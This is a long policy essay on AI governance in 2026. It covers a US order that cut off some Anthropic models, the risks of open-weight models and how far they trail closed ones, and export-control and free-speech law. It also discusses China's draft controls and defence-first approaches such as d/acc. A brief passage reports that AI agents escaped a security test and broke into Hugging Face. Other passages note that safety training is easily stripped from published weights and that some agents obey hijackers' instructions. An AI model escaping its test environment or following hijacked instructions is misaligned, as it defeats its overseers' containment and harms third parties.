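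The June directive came after Just Security's essay and complicates its argument, because the government shut down Anthropic's best models even though Anthropic was one of the leading companies. Some people suspected revenge. Anthropic had clashed with the Pentagon over the military use of Claude, and in March the Pentagon had labelled the company a "supply-chain risk", according to Arab News' *Anthropic cuts access to powerful AI models over government ‘national security’ order* (2026). On the other hand, the government lifted the controls within three weeks, and it also asked OpenAI to limit its model. But it made that request before OpenAI's launch, whereas its order to Anthropic came after the launch. The government has not published its criteria, so outsiders can't tell whether it treated the companies differently because of their models or because of its relationships with them.

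Foreign users learned that they could lose an American model overnight for reasons that had nothing to do with them. Axios reported that the shutdown weakened the cyber defences of allied countries. The Stimson Center expects some governments to turn to Chinese AI instead, which would give the United States less influence over how they use AI. But a Chinese supplier could withdraw its service just as suddenly, so a cautious government might prefer a published model that it can run itself. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* (2026) advises companies to consider checking their users' nationality, and they may start to do so.

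Few people in this dispute think the government should have no power to stop a release. Anthropic said in its June statement that officials should be able to block unsafe models through a process set out in law, with clear rules and technical evidence. An OpenAI executive told Politico that no single company should make such decisions alone. The Center for American Progress wants Congress to let the president restrict a model temporarily, with mandatory disclosure, court review and possibly a vote in Congress to overturn the decision. Under such a law, Lutnick could still have sent his letter on a Friday evening, but he would have had to give his reasons and be ready to defend them in court.

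## Open-weight AI models: restricting what can be copied

The US Commerce Department could cut off Anthropic's best models in a day because customers had never received a copy. An open-weight model cannot be cut off this way because its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, and anyone with the right hardware can download, run and alter it. The best open-weight models of 2026 were months behind the best closed ones. They came from China, so a government that wants to restrict them has to deal with foreign publishers as well as its own companies.

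### What publication gives away

Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel (2025) explain in *Beyond the Binary* that most developers of open-weight models keep the training data and some of the code to themselves, so outsiders can't rebuild the models from scratch. The models are therefore not fully open source, though people often call them that. Outsiders rarely need to rebuild a model, because the weights already contain the results of the expensive computing.

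*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, a July 2026 study by Britain's AI Security Institute, points out that a developer who publishes a model's weights permanently loses the controls that gated access provides, because people can pass copies on indefinitely. People who have the weights can often easily remove the model's training to refuse harmful requests, and even well-meaning users can weaken its safeguards by accident when they adapt it to a new purpose. Özcan and colleagues also mention reports that Meta's open models ended up in Chinese military projects despite a licence clause forbidding such use.

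Leaving dangerous material out of a model's training data may be a safeguard that still works after the model is published. In *Deep Ignorance* (2025), O'Brien, Casper and colleagues trained models without documents on dangerous biology, and the models still largely lacked that knowledge after prolonged attempts to train it into them. They could still use such information if someone supplied it along with the question. The method also suits biology better than hacking, because attackers need much of the same knowledge as programmers who repair software. Z.ai, a Chinese company, deliberately trained its GLM-5.3 model to find security flaws, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026).

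### The case for limits

A developer cannot undo a bad decision to publish a model's weights. If it finds out a month later that a closed model can do something dangerous, it can add a filter or take the model offline, but if it has published the weights, it can only warn people.

The least careful developer also decides whether a dangerous model gets published. Suppose ten companies have equally dangerous models, and each has an independent 5% chance of wrongly judging its model safe to publish. The chance that at least one of them publishes is 1 − 0.95^10, or about 40%. Real companies learn from each other, so their mistakes aren't independent, but caution at nine companies still can't stop a careless tenth from publishing its model.

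There is already some evidence of what an attacker could do with published weights. When Mozilla fixes a security flaw in its Firefox browser, the repaired code becomes public before most users receive the update, and an attacker can study the repair to find the flaw. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* reports that the open-weight model GLM-5.3 turned such fixes into working attacks on six Firefox releases, for roughly $1,000 each. An attacker who runs the model on a private computer has no account that a company could close. Nathan Lambert builds open models and defends them in Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering*, but he concedes that an open model as capable as Anthropic's Mythos is a harder case than earlier scares, which were more hypothetical.

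None of this threatens the survival of the human species. The more extreme worry is that a future model could guide a beginner through making a contagious pathogen. Publishing such a model would raise the number of people with that capability from a handful to perhaps millions, and in the earlier arithmetic of many holders, an increase like that greatly raised the risk. The one published laboratory trial found no such effect, but it used models from mid-2025. Özcan and colleagues argue that the absence of catastrophic misuse so far shouldn't be taken as evidence of safety. They are right that it is little guide to what stronger models could do, but it is also no reason to think a catastrophe is close.

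### The case for openness

In July 2026, AI agents running on OpenAI's closed models escaped from a security test and broke into Hugging Face, the main website where developers share models. Hugging Face's security team tried to use leading closed models to analyse the attack, but the models' safeguards blocked the requests, according to Manhattan Institute's *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*. The team finished the analysis on its own servers with GLM-5.2, an earlier Z.ai model.

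Clem Delangue, who runs Hugging Face, says that the systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more. Papadatos, of the safety group SaferAI, answers in The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't* that attackers adapt faster, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics within a week, sooner than a hospital can. The low patching rates from Project Glasswing support this argument. But a hospital is even worse off if it can't get access to a gated model, since the gang may have access through a stolen account.

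Price matters for defence too. *Open Models, Closed Minds* (Stout, 2026) argues that a $200-a-month subscription can't protect billions of devices, whereas a cheap local model might check them for suspicious messages and logs. When AISI simulated attacks on a company network, a full-length run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and $1.19 with the open model DeepSeek V4-Pro. DeepSeek's model got less far, but its lower price is available to criminals as well as defenders.

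Other benefits have little to do with security. A hospital or law firm can run an open model without sending confidential records to another company. Scientists can examine and alter the model's internal workings, which AISI says it needs to do for some of its safety research. Any company with servers can offer the model to customers, and this competition pushes the price towards the cost of computing.

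The political argument for open models is that nobody can take them away. Foreign customers who lost Fable 5 in June 2026 because of an American letter would have kept an open model. The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, thinks open models can prevent top-down control that would let a government interfere with people's access to information. The same property alarms the other side, because a government can't withdraw an open model from a terrorist any more than from a dissident.

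### Harm compared with what?

In *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024), Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues proposed judging open models by their marginal risk, meaning the harm a model adds beyond what people could already do with closed models, search engines and other existing tools. An analyst must identify a specific threat, establish how large it already is and how well existing defences work, and then show how much risk the open model adds. The analyst must also assess how easily people could defend against that added risk, and state the assumptions behind the analysis. They compared earlier studies of misuse with these requirements and found the evidence insufficient to determine how much risk open models added.

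OpenAI ran a test of this kind before it published its gpt-oss models in August 2025. Its researchers made altered versions designed to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking. They did worse than o3, one of OpenAI's closed models, and in biology they were at most slightly better than open models already available to download. OpenAI decided that publication would add little risk. It was judging its own product, but it made the right comparison, because it tested what an attacker could turn the model into rather than whether the original refused harmful requests.

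The result depends heavily on the baseline. An open model adds little to what criminals can do if they can easily get past the filters on equally capable closed models, but it could add a lot if those filters mostly work. Researchers can also set the baseline too high by overstating what existing models can do. Soon after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, the security company AISLE gave other models the relevant pieces of code from Anthropic's public examples. The Decoder's *The myth of Claude Mythos crumbles* reports that all eight models tested, including some small, open ones, spotted one of the showcase flaws. The test was a useful check on the publicity, but AISLE had told the models where to look, and finding the right few lines in a huge program is much of the work.

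Repeating the test can also hide a large cumulative increase in attackers' capabilities. If each new open model makes attackers 10% more capable than the last one did, every release looks minor, yet ten releases make them about 2.6 times as capable. A regulator who compares each model only with its predecessor will never find a good moment to object. Comparing each model with what was available on a fixed date, or with what defenders can currently withstand, would avoid this.

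### How far behind are open models?

Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open models trailed the best closed models by an average of four months. It compared them using an index that combines scores from many benchmarks. For each day from 1 January to 28 May, the researchers took the open model with the highest score and looked for the latest date on which the best closed model wasn't significantly better. They counted the time from that date to the day in question as the lag.

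"Not significantly better" is a lenient standard. Because benchmark scores are uncertain, the researchers recalculated the index many times from random resamples of the data, and counted an open model as having caught up if it scored higher in at least 5% of them. When they required the open model's main score to be higher, the lag rose to six months. Open models also tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, possibly because their developers train them harder for the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that the gap is almost twice as large as public benchmarks show. The index also leaves out models that companies have not released.

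AISI tested two open models, only on hacking. It gave them 70 short tasks, with five attempts at each, and found GLM-5.2 comparable to the best closed models released four months earlier. It also tested them on the simulated company network that Mythos Preview had been the first to take over. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. In 2025, AISI had measured gaps of six to ten months between open and closed models. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, agreed that GLM-5.2's hacking ability was similar to that of Claude Opus 4.6, released in February.

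| Estimate | What the researchers measured | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability, over many benchmarks | 4 months, or 6 by a stricter standard |
| AISI, July 2026 | Short hacking tasks | 4 months for GLM-5.2, 5 for DeepSeek V4-Pro |
| AISI, July 2026 | A long attack on a simulated network | Just under 7 months for GLM-5.2 |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | An index of hacking ability | 6 to 7 months for GLM-5.3 |

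AISI considers its network result the weaker evidence because it comes from a smaller set of tests. AISI also made no special effort to get the best performance from the open models, so the true lag may be slightly shorter. Most importantly, the estimate describes the frontier only up to February 2026, and the institute said it could not predict how soon open models would match the big jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

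### Did an open model catch up with Mythos?

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. If open models trail by four to seven months in hacking, one of them should have matched it between 7 August and 7 November.

At first the forecast looked accurate. On 14 August Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 and said it would hold back the weights for two weeks while it tested and strengthened the safeguards. Baptista and Chen reported for Reuters that, by the company's own figures, the model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests whether a model can find security flaws and confirm that they are real. A second-hand forum post, *Claude Mythos Preview*, gives Mythos Preview 83.1% on the same test. If both figures are right, an open model could find flaws about as well as Mythos Preview less than five months after that model's debut.

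Open models have done less well at turning flaws into working attacks, Mythos Preview's other strength. On ExploitBench, which measures this skill, Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 and 78.0% for Anthropic's later Mythos 5. British and American government testers had earlier found that Kimi K3, an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot, beat GLM-5.2 at hacking but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, according to The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*.

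On 16 October, Epoch AI estimated that GLM-5.3 matched the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Six to seven months before the model's release in August was January or February, before Mythos Preview came out. Six to seven months before mid-October was mid-March to mid-April, around the time Mythos Preview came out. Either way, the best open model had not clearly caught up with Mythos Preview after six months. It is less certain whether open models had caught up by December, because one published later in the autumn could have closed the remaining gap. If none did, the lag behind Mythos Preview reached eight months on 7 December, longer than AISI's range.

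Restricting access may itself have lengthened the lag between closed and open models. Developers can train a model on another model's answers, a technique called distillation. According to Stout, Anthropic found that three Chinese companies had collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts, and the White House accused Moonshot of building Kimi K3 from Anthropic's Fable. Only about 200 organisations used Mythos Preview, so rivals had far fewer chances to copy it. Nobody has shown that this lengthened the lag, but if it did, restricting a closed model also delays open ones for a while.

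### Four kinds of ban

People who want to restrict open models may have quite different rules in mind:

| Rule | What it could achieve | Whom it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| Ban on publishing weights | Keep a dangerous model from everybody except its developer's approved users | Developers in other countries, and anyone who already has a copy |
| Ban or conditions on hosting | Take away cheap, easy access over the internet | People who run the model on their own or rented machines |
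| Ban on use by government or companies | Protect those users from a faulty or hostile model | Criminals |
| Licence above a threshold | Force an outside check before the strongest models come out | Dangerous models that fall below the threshold |

Only a ban on publishing model weights could keep a capability scarce, and it would have to take effect before the weights are released and cover every country with a capable developer. An American ban today would mostly stop American companies from competing with Z.ai, DeepSeek and Moonshot.

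Hosting companies could check who uses large models, but a criminal can avoid those checks by renting a general-purpose server and installing the model without telling the owner. Most people don't own enough memory to run a large model. GLM-5.3 has 320 billion parameters, according to *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains*. Stored at one byte each, they would fill 320 gigabytes, the entire memory of four Nvidia H100 chips. But renting a server that large costs tens of dollars an hour at most. The amount of hardware needed to match a given model also falls quickly. Epoch AI found in 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year or less earlier.

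A licence could depend on computing power, model size or tested ability. The first two are easy to measure, but better training methods keep making smaller models more capable, so both become less reliable guides to danger, and a fixed limit on chips becomes less effective. Tested ability is more closely related to the danger. Özcan and colleagues prefer a tiered system based on it, in which developers open a model only as far as they can show that its risks are manageable. Someone would have to decide what evidence is enough, and today one company can publish a model that another would consider too dangerous.

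Z.ai voluntarily held back the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks, while selected security partners used the model in controlled conditions. Gabriel Wagner of Concordia AI, a Beijing AI safety organisation, told Reuters that he knew of no Chinese developer that had previously cited safety publicly as the reason for such a delay, according to eWeek's *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*. Z.ai then released the weights under a licence that allows almost any use. Maintainers took about two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw found by Mythos Preview, so the delay could have helped with a few urgent repairs but not with thousands.

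### What Washington left alone

The Trump administration's unpublished framework for reviewing frontier models states that nothing in it restricts open models after their release, according to Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China*. This makes sense for a voluntary scheme, since the government cannot withhold a model that is already public, and Chinese companies have little reason to seek its approval. But it puts the burden on the American companies that can still control their models. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told Axios that the administration seems to fear a closed AI oligopoly more than Chinese competition.

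Officials have also considered an executive order that would let American companies host Chinese models only if they guaranteed the models' security and accepted liability for any breach. Since nobody can guarantee that, the order might have worked as a ban. The Commerce Department weighed putting Chinese developers on its Entity List, a trade blacklist, and security agencies considered advising people not to use Chinese models.

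Two House committee chairmen, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, went further in November 2026. Their report's 12 recommendations, none of which is law, include banning Chinese models from federal systems, federal contract work and sensitive parts of critical infrastructure such as power and water. Their staff had spent seven months examining how companies including Airbnb and DoorDash used these models. According to Yeni Şafak, the report did not establish that this use had led to any cyberattack or leak.

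Even without a known attack, a power company can reasonably refuse to use Chinese models. In 2025 CAISI found that agents built on DeepSeek's models were on average 12 times as likely to follow a hijacker's instructions as agents built on leading American models, the Manhattan Institute reports. There is no public evidence that the Chinese government has planted a hidden flaw in any model, but a buyer has no reliable way to check.

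This policy is about suppliers, though, and does nothing to keep dangerous abilities from spreading, because hackers will not obey a rule for federal contractors. If the danger lies in what anyone can do with the weights, an American model is as risky as a Chinese one. The chairmen in fact want more open models, as long as Americans make them, and propose a national effort to develop some. The Manhattan Institute would protect American companies from antitrust law if they regularly published capable models that had passed an independent risk check.

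### Can a government forbid publishing numbers?

Joe Khawam analysed the export-control half of this question in *Lawfare* in September 2026, and Ben Vagle analysed the free-speech half there in October.

American export rules are poorly suited to restricting weights that are already public. Stout notes that they generally don't cover freely published software, and that the Entity List limits what Americans may send to a listed company but doesn't stop anyone from downloading that company's free model. The Biden administration's short-lived rule of January 2025 required licences to export the weights of closed models trained with more than 10^26 FLOP. But it exempted published weights, so a company could have released its model worldwide without a licence.

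The president also has emergency powers over trade, but the law that grants them exempts "informational materials". Courts relied on that exemption to block parts of the first Trump administration's restrictions on TikTok in 2020. Congress could pass a new law without the exemption, but that law would have to satisfy the First Amendment.

*Bernstein* and the other encryption cases left open whether the law protects weights as speech. The argument for protection is that scientists publish weights to share their results, so requiring permission first is a prior restraint. The argument against is that weights are billions of numbers that people use to run a model, not to learn what the author thinks. A court that accepts the second view might still give weights some protection, as the court in the DVD case did with code, while allowing a narrow rule aimed at what the weights do. It would then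 be more likely to uphold a licence requirement triggered by a model's tested hacking ability than one triggered by the opinions the model expresses.

Chinese publishers working in China have no First Amendment rights, but Americans have a right to receive foreign material. In *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965), the Supreme Court struck down a law that made people ask the post office to deliver communist propaganda from abroad. The government's best recent precedent came in January 2025, when the Court upheld the law that required TikTok's Chinese owner to sell the app or lose access to American app stores and hosting. The Court relied on the danger that China could collect data on 170 million American users. That reasoning might support limits on a chatbot that runs on servers in China, but not on a downloaded model that sends no data back.

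### China's own draft controls

In October 2026 China's commerce and science ministries made the most direct attempt to restrict the export of open models, proposing to add 23 AI technologies to the list of those that need approval before they leave the country. According to Shivam (2026), in *How China's proposed AI export controls could affect open-weight ecosystem*, the proposal would cover large models that reach 10^26 FLOP of training or two trillion parameters, or that rank in the world's top ten on relevant leaderboards. It also covers technology from models trained on important Chinese data, and AI agents for defence and critical infrastructure. Foreigners could still use Chinese models over the internet, so the rules would restrict the release of weights more than access to the service.

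The numerical limits would cover few of the models that worry Washington. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek V4-Pro took slightly under 10^25 FLOP to train, about a tenth of the compute threshold, and GLM-5.3 has less than a fifth of the parameters needed to meet the size threshold. If meeting one test is enough, the leaderboard test would matter most. The models it covered would change with the rankings, and a developer might not know until after publication whether its model had made the top ten.

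A ministry spokesperson promised that open-source technology would be cleared immediately once a company applied. The approval requirement could therefore be a formality, or it could give officials advance notice of releases and a chance to stop them. Alex Colville, an analyst at the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, said it was unclear what the promise would mean in practice, and that the new requirements could delay or prevent partnerships between Chinese developers and foreign cloud companies. The requirements were still proposals when the public consultation closed on 15 November.

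The ministries want to protect Chinese technology and national security, so the draft would not keep a dangerous model from people inside China. It could still limit what people elsewhere can download, and foreign developers now depend heavily on Chinese releases. According to the Manhattan Institute, Chinese open models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, against 36.5% for American ones. The draft reportedly exempts weights that are already public, which nobody could recall. People who chose Chinese models so that no government could switch them off would therefore keep the ones they have, but Beijing could block their access to later models.

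## Building defences instead of restricting access

The best open AI models are only months behind the closed ones, so several writers think governments should put less effort into stopping dangerous technology from spreading and more into limiting the harm it can do once it spreads. For example, a hacker gains nothing from a software flaw that everyone has patched, and an airborne virus spreads more slowly through buildings with clean air.

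### Buterin's d/acc

Vitalik Buterin, the creator of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, set out one version of this idea in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He was responding partly to effective accelerationism, or e/acc, a movement that wants technology in general to advance faster. Buterin sympathises but wants to choose which technologies to speed up. He calls his approach d/acc, or "decentralized and democratic, differential defensive acceleration". "Differential" means that protective technologies should advance faster than dangerous ones. "Decentralized" means that the protection shouldn't depend on a small group that decides who counts as a threat.

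Buterin thinks good defences protect freedom as well as lives. He credits Switzerland's mountains with helping it survive as a loose state, in which cantons hold a lot of power and referendums settle major questions. He says the same of the self-governing peoples of Zomia, a highland region of Asia. In *d/acc*, he predicts that where defence is hard, people will fight one another until the strongest party rules everyone.

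Mountains clearly aren't enough, since Afghanistan is mountainous. Buterin's everyday examples are more convincing. A government that can produce a vaccine quickly has less reason to punish people for spreading a disease, and secure computers give the police less reason to invade everyone's privacy in search of hackers.

*The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* models two states that choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. Both do best when defence has a large advantage. They do worst when attackers have a moderate advantage, because they must then pay for large arsenals to deter each other, and any war is large. A defence programme that only reduced attackers' advantage from large to moderate could therefore leave states worse off. The model covers wars between states, so it offers little evidence about terrorists or hackers.

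Buterin divides defence into four areas:

| Area | Some of his examples |
|---|---|
| Physical infrastructure | Satellite internet, and tools that let people live without long supply chains |
| Biology | Air filters, germ-killing ultraviolet lamps, monitoring of sewage for viruses, open-source vaccines |
| Computers | Security chips in phones, hardened operating systems, and cryptography that lets people prove their citizenship without giving their names |
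| Information | Prediction markets, and the Community Notes system on X, which displays corrections that users with different politics agree on |

He imagines a pandemic in 2042 in which pocket devices test the air for the virus. About 60% of people voluntarily put on a mask when the device beeps and stay home if they are infected. Because buildings already filter their air, the outbreak dies out within two months.

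Building defences could work because the effects of separate measures multiply. Suppose each infected person would normally infect three others. If filters halve that number and voluntary precautions cut the remainder by 40%, each person infects 0.9 others, and the outbreak shrinks. But if each person would normally infect ten others, the same measures only reduce that number to three, and the virus keeps spreading.

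Buterin was most persuaded by the criticism that AI might surpass people within a few years, before anyone could build these defences. He would respond first with legal liability for harm, which could fall on the users, operators and developers of AI, and on the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a catastrophe. Making owners liable would give them a strong reason to secure their computers, but a hospital that can't afford security staff would then face lawsuits as well as the attack. His fallback is the emergency limit on AI chips. He considers both measures stopgaps and notes that liability wouldn't restrain armies, which he thinks are the most likely source of an AI disaster.

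Buterin would rather restrict everyone equally than let a few keep the technology. In nine Twitter polls, he asked whether people would prefer to delay highly advanced AI for a decade or let a single group monopolise it for that long. The majority chose delay every time, whether the group was a company, a government or an international body. The polls were small, and people who answer Twitter polls aren't typical of the public, but the results suggest that some people resist AI regulation because they oppose monopoly.

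### Why nonproliferation is brittle

In an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan call nonproliferation brittle because it relies on a single chokepoint. If somebody leaks a model's weights or finds a much cheaper way to train one, the barrier fails everywhere at once, and a society that has relied on it has no other protection.

For years, the NSA reportedly kept secret a tool for breaking into computers running Microsoft Windows. In April 2017 a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published it, and in May somebody used it to spread WannaCry, a program that locked more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries. Britain's health service had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Secrecy stopped protecting Windows users once the tool leaked, but a patch Microsoft had released in March still protected the computers on which people had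 installed it.

Kapoor and Narayanan also worry about what governments would do to keep a failing barrier in place. They describe three marks of an "extraordinary" intervention:

- It restricts people because of a harm that somebody predicts, without clear evidence that the harm will occur.
- It burdens people who aren't directly responsible, such as a company whose product a criminal might misuse.
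- It bypasses normal lawmaking, for example through an emergency declaration or an executive order.

They demand a stronger justification for a measure the more of these marks it has. By this test, they consider export controls on chips modest, and they think voluntary testing before release could give defenders time. The order that shut down Anthropic's Fable 5 in June 2026 arguably had all three marks.

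Their longer essay *AI as Normal Technology*, also for the Knight First Amendment Institute, explains why they would put most defences outside the model. A criminal who wants to trick an employee into revealing a password may ask a model to summarise the employee's public profile and write a persuasive email. Both requests look harmless, and neither shows how the criminal will combine the results. An email filter or a browser that blocks fake websites can stop the attack whether a person or a model wrote the message.

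Some supporters of building defences want AI-assisted security testing of software for schools, hospitals, power grids and small businesses. They also want to extend rewards for reporting flaws beyond technology companies' products. For biology, they want better screening of DNA orders, closer tracking of dangerous materials, and tests in which trusted experts try to obtain a weapon to find gaps in the safeguards.

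Screening DNA orders is itself a restriction, so the two sides disagree less than they appear to. Kapoor and Narayanan mainly object to restricting a general-purpose tool that millions of people use for harmless purposes. They accept restrictions at a narrow step just before the harm, where fewer innocent people are affected. This works for pathogens because an attacker still has to get physical materials. It is harder for hacking, because a hacker with a capable model may need nothing else that an authority could withhold.

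### Toner's adaptation buffer

Many opponents of restriction show only that it won't work. Helen Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, points out that this does nothing about the danger. She accepts that AI could help terrorists kill thousands or even millions of people, that some will try, and that society isn't ready. She rejects only the conclusion that governments must therefore indefinitely prevent dangerous models from spreading.

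Toner distinguishes between restricting the most advanced models and restricting a fixed capability. Training the most advanced model of the day keeps getting more expensive, so an authority can watch the few companies able to do it. But once one model can help a novice make smallpox, building another that can do the same gets cheaper every year. She compares this to a world in which making a nuclear bomb takes less and less uranium. Inspectors would start by watching enrichment plants and end up suspecting anyone who owned a large plot of land, because ordinary soil contains a little uranium.

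Toner would treat the time before a capability spreads as a buffer in which to prepare. Governments could train the companies that run power and water systems, stockpile protective equipment, and build factories that can switch quickly to a new vaccine. Developers can lengthen the buffer by holding back a capability for a while, which Toner supports, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability earlier, so that preparations start before any model has it. In early 2025 she thought the buffer had already begun for AI that helps novices make known pathogens.

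Toner thinks attacks could still do enormous damage if several new threats arrive within a few years, or if security at power and water companies proves very hard to improve.

### Changing the order of inventions

All three proposals rely on a principle called differential technology development. *Differential technology development* (Sandbrink, Hobbs and colleagues, 2022) defines it as changing when technologies arrive so that some reduce the risks from others. Governments would speed up three kinds of technology. Safety technologies make a risky technology less harmful, as carbon capture does for a coal power station. Defensive technologies protect people from the risky technology, and substitutes replace it, as low-emission energy can replace coal.

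Anders Sandberg, who co-wrote the paper, says in a separate chapter, *Differential Technology Development*, that he sees no strong reason why vaccines had to come after long sea voyages. If they had come first, they could have prevented the epidemics that Europeans brought to the Americas. An early defence can be valuable even if it does nothing to prevent the dangerous technology. Maxwell Tabarrok's proposal to speed up all research is less selective, because it would bring the dangerous inventions sooner too.

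Sandbrink and colleagues think differential technology development can still help after a harmful technology has spread widely, when restricting information usually can't. But it requires officials to predict which inventions will help defenders more than attackers, which is hard because so many are dual use.

Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, found that the answer can depend on how much both sides invest. Imagine a program with N flaws. An attacker finds A of them at random, and a defender independently finds D of them and repairs those. The attacker can expect to have this many usable flaws left:

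A × (1 − D/N)

If the program has 100 flaws and each side finds 10, the defender will on average have repaired one of the attacker's 10, leaving nine that the attacker can use. If each side finds 50, the attacker can use 25. If each finds 90, the number falls back to nine, and if both find all 100, it falls to zero. Better tools on both sides therefore help attackers at first and defenders later.

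Their model of a ground invasion shows the same pattern. When both armies are small, the attacker can concentrate on a gap in the line, but when both are large, the defender can hold the whole border. France's Maginot Line, for instance, didn't extend along the Belgian border, and Germany went round it in 1940.

This supports giving defenders powerful AI, but the model assumes that they repair everything they find. By November 2026, maintainers of open-source software had patched only about 12% of the flaws that Anthropic had reported to them. The table shows what happens if defenders never get beyond that rate:

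| Flaws each side finds, out of 100 | Left for the attacker if defenders repair all they find | Left if they repair 12% of what they find |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 9 | 10 |
| 50 | 25 | 47 |
| 90 | 9 | 80 |
| 100 | 0 | 88 |

In the last column, better tools only ever help the attacker. The 12% is probably too low as a permanent rate, but it shows that money may be better spent on repairing flaws than on finding them. The results also depend on two other assumptions. Garfinkel and Dafoe found that defenders do better if attackers and defenders tend to find the same flaws, which seems likely when both sides use similar AI models. Defenders do worse if programmers keep adding new flaws.

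The pattern also requires a limited number of weak points that defenders can eventually cover. Garfinkel and Dafoe doubt that missile defence meets their conditions. Vaccines against particular viruses may not meet them either, because an attacker can choose or design another virus. Cleaning the air is more promising, since every airborne virus has to travel through it, whatever its genes. This supports Buterin's emphasis on filters and Toner's interest in drugs that work against many viruses.

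### The race between spread and defence

Suppose a capability becomes public L months after it first appears at the frontier, and the defence against it takes T months to deploy. If defenders start when the capability appears, people are exposed for T − L months, or not at all if T is shorter than L. Toner's early forecasts let defenders start months before the capability appears, and those months count towards L.

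Deployment times vary a lot, even for one kind of defence. Maintainers needed about two weeks to patch a serious Mythos Preview flaw, but users still have to install the patch. Verizon's *2024 Data Breach Investigations Report* found that organisations took about 55 days after a patch was available to fix half of a set of flaws that attackers were known to exploit. About 8% were still unfixed after a year.

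The genome of the virus that causes COVID-19 went online in January 2020, and Britain authorised the first fully tested vaccine that December. By the end of 2021, more than half the world's people had received at least one dose, but in low-income countries fewer than one in ten had.

With L at six months, close to the recent lag of open AI models, these times give:

| Defence | T, in months | Months exposed |
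|---|---|---|
| Users have patched half of the serious flaws | About 2 | None |
| Users have patched 92% of them | About 12 | 6 |
| Regulators have authorised a vaccine | 11 | 5 |
| More than half the world has had one dose | 24 | 18 |

Attackers will look for the organisations that are slowest to patch, so the average patching speed is a poor guide to safety. *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* (2025) notes that there are already more flaws than attackers can exploit. Many badly defended organisations may have escaped so far only because nobody had time to attack them, and AI could remove that protection.

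The vaccine rows are too optimistic for a newly designed virus. Nobody can start on a matching vaccine until they know the virus's genome, which may not be until people fall ill. The six months would then help only with general preparations, such as factories and masks.

Adding a month to L reduces exposure as much as taking a month off T. But holding back a capability deprives honest users of it, and this loss recurs with each new dangerous capability, whereas a faster way to deploy patches or vaccines can be reused. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each month of delay costs society $3 billion in lost benefits, while permanently cutting a month from T costs $8 billion. Delaying two capabilities by a month each would cost $6 billion, less than the permanent improvement, but delaying a third would bring the total to $9 billion.

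For pandemics, even rough figures make a strong case for shortening T. The American programme to speed up COVID-19 vaccines cost about $18 billion. The International Monetary Fund estimated that the pandemic would cost the world economy $13.8 trillion by the end of 2024, or about $230 billion a month if spread evenly over five years. If getting vaccines a month earlier avoided even a tenth of one month's loss, it would save $23 billion, more than the whole programme cost. In 2021 the G7 governments backed a target of having vaccines ready within 100 days of identifying a new threat, which would cut the 11 months to a little over three.

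Delay still has one advantage because a company can withhold a model today, while new factories and repair teams take years to build. Some delay is therefore justified while defences are being built. But each additional month is harder to get, because the delay ends as soon as one capable developer publishes its model. Two extra months also help little if the defences are 18 months late.

Speed also matters within a single attack. *Defending Against Intelligent Attackers at Large Scales* (2025) models intruders who must get past a series of defences before anyone detects them, and finds that the chance of a breach depends strongly on the relative speed of attackers and defenders. AI may speed up both. But defenders can slow attacks down, for example by limiting transfers or requiring a person to approve risky actions, and attackers often have to move slowly anyway to avoid setting off alarms.

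### Attacks without an affordable defence

Defenders can fail even when they have better technology. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (2023) gives the example of terrorists using a fairly good AI model to design a toxin for which even a much better model might not find a cure.

Buterin draws confidence from smog, acid rain and the hole in the ozone layer, all of which people reduced after noticing the damage. But those problems grew over decades, which left time to respond. A contagious pathogen could kill millions of people before anyone had learned much from it. Mirror bacteria might leave no second chance, and the scientists who studied them found little prospect of an adequate defence. Building a defence against a threat like that would effectively take forever, so delay alone only postpones the harm, and the sensible policy is not to build the organism.

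Defenders of d/acc can reply that such cases are rare and that general defences, such as clean air and local food supplies, would at least save some people. They can also support a narrow ban on a particular organism without accepting restrictions on AI models or biology as a whole. Buterin says nuclear nonproliferation has succeeded so far, but he doesn't think such strategies can work forever.

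It isn't clear that attackers have a lasting advantage in hacking. *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) notes that cyberattacks have played a fairly limited part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine. This gives some support to the view that cyberattacks help attackers less than people once believed, though Russia's army may just have found missiles more useful.

### Who pays, and who organises?

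Kapoor and Narayanan admit that governments have neglected resilience. Building it would require Congress to fund it, agencies to cooperate, and thousands of hospitals and towns to do the work. A president acting alone can restrict a company, and the company bears most of the visible cost. This makes restriction tempting even where defence would work better.

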